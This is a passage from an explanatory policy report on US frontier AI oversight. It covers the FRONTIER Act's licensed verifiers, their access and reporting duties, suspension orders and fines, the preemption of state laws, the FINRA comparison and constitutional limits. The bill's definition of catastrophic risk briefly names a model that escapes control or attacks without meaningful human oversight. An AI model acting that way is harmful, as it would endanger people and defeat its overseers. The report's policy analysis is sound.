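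California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In its original form, the bill let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill failed, and California has since passed the law that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.

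Connecticut's pilot scheme, created in 2026, allows up to five approved verifiers. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

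### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed American plan for licensed verifiers is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees that day and lists no later action. Members are still working on alternatives. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a separate proposal on 19 November.

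The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives larger companies more duties. Each category in the table also has the duties of the categories above it.

| Category | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
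| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Keep a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

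At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $5 billion in about five weeks. A company's affiliates count towards the thresholds, so a laboratory owned by Google or Meta could not escape them by having little revenue of its own. But a company has to meet both financial tests, so an independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, however dangerous its models were.

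Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That could become a problem as training gets more efficient. Ball put the improvement in algorithms at around 400% a year in 2025. If progress continued at anything like that rate, a company could soon train a model as capable as today's best and stay below the computing power threshold.

### What the verifier may see

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. A very large developer would then choose a licensed verifier, which raises the problems of letting a company hire its own inspector. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were staying independent.

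Once hired, a verifier would have much wider access than METR had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Under the bill, a developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer may set security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier must disclose any important limits on its work. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally.

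The verifier must report at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the government's copy. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials can challenge excessive redactions.

The assessments would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the first one with room for a client gets its licence. If the Under Secretary used all the time allowed, developers could go without a licensed verifier for at least a year and a half.

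### What counts as acceptable risk

The verifier must judge whether a developer does enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

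Two honest verifiers could apply this test to the same model and disagree. Suppose both expect the model to bring $20 billion in benefits and see a 1% chance that it causes a disaster. A verifier that puts the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at $3 trillion would calculate an expected loss of $30 billion and fail it. The developer could hire the verifier that would pass its model.

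In Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would settle such questions before private regulators started work. The FRONTIER Act directs verifiers to weigh benefits against risks but leaves much of that judgment to them. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences between verifiers by setting minimum requirements for assessments or rejecting a verifier's plan.

The bill gives verifiers a good reason to put their warnings in writing. If models a verifier approved turn out to be unacceptably risky, the Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This should offset some of the temptation to please a client. It could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing many minor recommendations, which would make the serious ones easier to miss.

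However, the bill protects licensed verifiers, even careless ones, from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A seriously injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Small verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, since one verdict could bankrupt them, but this protection goes much further than a limit on damages. Developers get no such protection, so the bill leaves out the central bargain of Ball's plan and SB 813.

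### The verifier reports and the government stops

If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as it can, and within 72 hours. The verifier cannot block the model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the order could come first. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in court.

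Less urgent findings have weaker consequences. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about each report, and the verifier then has a week to give the Under Secretary its opinion of that response. But the bill does not make it an offence to refuse the verifier's recommendations, so a developer could answer on time, do very little, and still launch. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap, because the bill allows rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

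A developer's own safety framework could constrain it more, because large developers would have to follow the frameworks they publish or face fines. A promise not to release a model before it passed certain tests would become enforceable. A developer could still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its original pause commitment. The developer would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of an important change, but would not need permission as long as the new version met the government's minimum requirements.

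| Plan | Must developers take part? | Who picks the verifier? | What may it see? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | Yes | The developer, from licensed regulators | What the regulator's rules require | The regulator enforces its rules |
| Ball's opt-in scheme | No | The developer, from licensed bodies | What the private body's rules require | Possible loss of certificate and legal protection |
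| SB 813, original version | No | The developer, from approved bodies | What the private body's rules require | Possible loss of certificate and its help in court |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, if large | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Publication, and fines if the developer broke its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Yes, if very large | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Publication, and possible suspension if the danger is imminent |

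### What it would cost to disobey

Suppose a developer denies its verifier access to a new model for 30 days because the tests would delay the launch by a month. The maximum fine is $1 million a day for each violation, so the developer would owe at most $30 million for this one. In the earlier example, a month's delay would cost $250 million in sales. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would make more money by refusing. Prosecutors would need to prove nine separate violations over the same 30 days before the fines exceeded the lost sales.

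The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to open its records. Managers who ignored the order would risk penalties for contempt, which would probably worry them more than the fine. But getting an order takes time, and the launch might happen first.

Disobeying a suspension would be far more expensive. The maximum fine is $10 million a day for each violation, or $300 million over 30 days, which is more than the developer would lose by waiting. Anyone who deliberately broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. A public launch can't be hidden, so the chance of detection would be close to 100%, though secret use inside the company would be harder to catch.

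The bill therefore gives private verifiers better access than any of them has now, but leaves nearly all the leverage with the government. A developer could still lose customers or insurance over a bad report. If it lost neither, a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to delay a launch over a danger that was serious but not imminent.

### Supporters and critics

*What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects praise for the bill from a broad group of organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he wanted changes and expected it to be hard to pass. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that competing verifiers can keep up with AI, unlike fixed rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument and liked that the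 bill left smaller companies alone. These comments are a poor guide to overall opinion because a sponsor's office chose them and Fathom has long promoted this kind of law.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit requirement in September 2026. OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. It may have had commercial reasons as well as concern for safety. A rule that also covers its largest American rivals would disadvantage OpenAI less than acting alone, and the requirement would not make it wait for a verifier's approval before a launch.

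Many campaign groups want stronger legislation. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The letter does not mention the FRONTIER Act, which would meet the request for audits but not the one about states. The Act would only partly meet the request for standards, because officials would set minimum requirements while developers and verifiers filled in much of the detail.

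### Should federal rules replace state laws?

The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was more contentious. It would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years and overridden a California law on disclosing training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

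The FRONTIER Act would block fewer state laws than the draft. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk through rules on transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They could still protect children, apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But the Act's restriction has no end date, while the draft's would have lasted three years.

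The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill aims to override. Supporters argue that developers need a single national standard. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform rules with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

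AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, likes the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This is reasonable, because developers could otherwise have fewer obligations for a year or more. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year after the bill became law, and the verifiers would take longer to put in place, but the bill doesn't delay its override of state laws to match. Congress could fix this by delaying the override, without giving up a national standard.

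### Could the government do the job itself?

Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to supervise verifiers would need them less. This objection applies to all these plans and is especially strong for the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether each verifier's methods were good enough, and the Secretary might have only days to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to suspend. Officials could not do either job well without people who understood frontier models.

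Ball replies that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach to governing AI works best. Competing private bodies could try several approaches at once. If a single agency chose a poor test, every developer might use it for years. The same test would do less damage if only one of five verifiers used it, and people might notice its flaws by comparing it with the others.

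Officials could also check a sample of the verifiers' work without doing all of it themselves. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, so officials could use one verifier to check another, much like the repeat tests in Gujarat. But the bill does not require regular checks of this kind.

This reply justifies using private inspectors, but it doesn't justify having a weak government. An agency that couldn't tell a good verifier from a bad one would license both, and developers might then choose the bad one. Congress would have to fund a capable agency as well as create a market for verifiers.

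### FINRA and the stockbrokers

American stockbrokers already answer to a private body with government backing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In 2021 FINRA made the trading app Robinhood pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

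The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress created this system in 1938, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

FINRA meets all five conditions for leverage. It controls access to the market, inspects its members, punishes those that break its rules, and has the SEC's backing, and most members can't switch to a more lenient body. Unlike a verifier with only a few clients, it can also expel a typical small member and lose little fee revenue.

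The FINRA comparison is better evidence for government backing than for competition between regulators, because most brokers have no alternative to FINRA. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have inspection powers but could not write binding rules or punish a developer.

Even FINRA has missed serious fraud. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had failed to act on warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. The SEC missed warnings about Stanford too, so direct government regulation would not necessarily have worked better.

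### How much power can Congress give away?

The US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with miners on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld another coal law, under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to adopt them. A private body can generally advise or help officials, as long as the officials keep control.

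Courts still disagree about how much control the officials need. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. A federal appeals court rejected the arrangement in 2022 because the commission had too little power over the rules, so Congress gave the commission more. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the private authority could investigate and punish without enough supervision. Two other appeals courts upheld the law.

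In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, because the company makes recommendations to a government agency, which makes the decisions. The Court then told the appeals courts to reconsider the horse racing cases.

FINRA faced a similar challenge in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that it probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any government official considered the case.

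A law that let a private verifier block a launch on its own authority would face the same objection, since a developer could lose $250 million in sales while waiting a month for officials to review the decision. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this constitutional problem, partly because its verifiers have so little power. They report to officials, who decide what to do.

These limits apply only to power that comes from the government. Google did not need approval from the SEC or anyone else to stop trusting Entrust, because it was deciding what its own browser would accept. A cloud provider could refuse to host an untested model on the same basis, although antitrust law might still apply.

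### When the government acts alone

The US government has already taken frontier models off the market without a private verifier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis notes that an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

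The withdrawal lasted 19 days, longer than any delay that a private body is publicly known to have forced on a frontier developer. This shows that the government can constrain a developer, but not that the government made the right decision. A government acting alone can stop a safe model by mistake, or use safety as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about such punishment because it was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models.

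The FRONTIER Act would both create this power and limit it. The Secretary would have to explain each order, notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. But officials who cited a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls as they did in June.

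Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whose comments Trahan's office also published, argues that outside evaluation would give the government a better option than rushed executive-branch decisions. A verifier that already knew Anthropic's models could have told officials within days how dangerous they were and which safeguards would make them acceptable. The Secretary could still ignore a verifier's advice to stop a model or to leave it alone.
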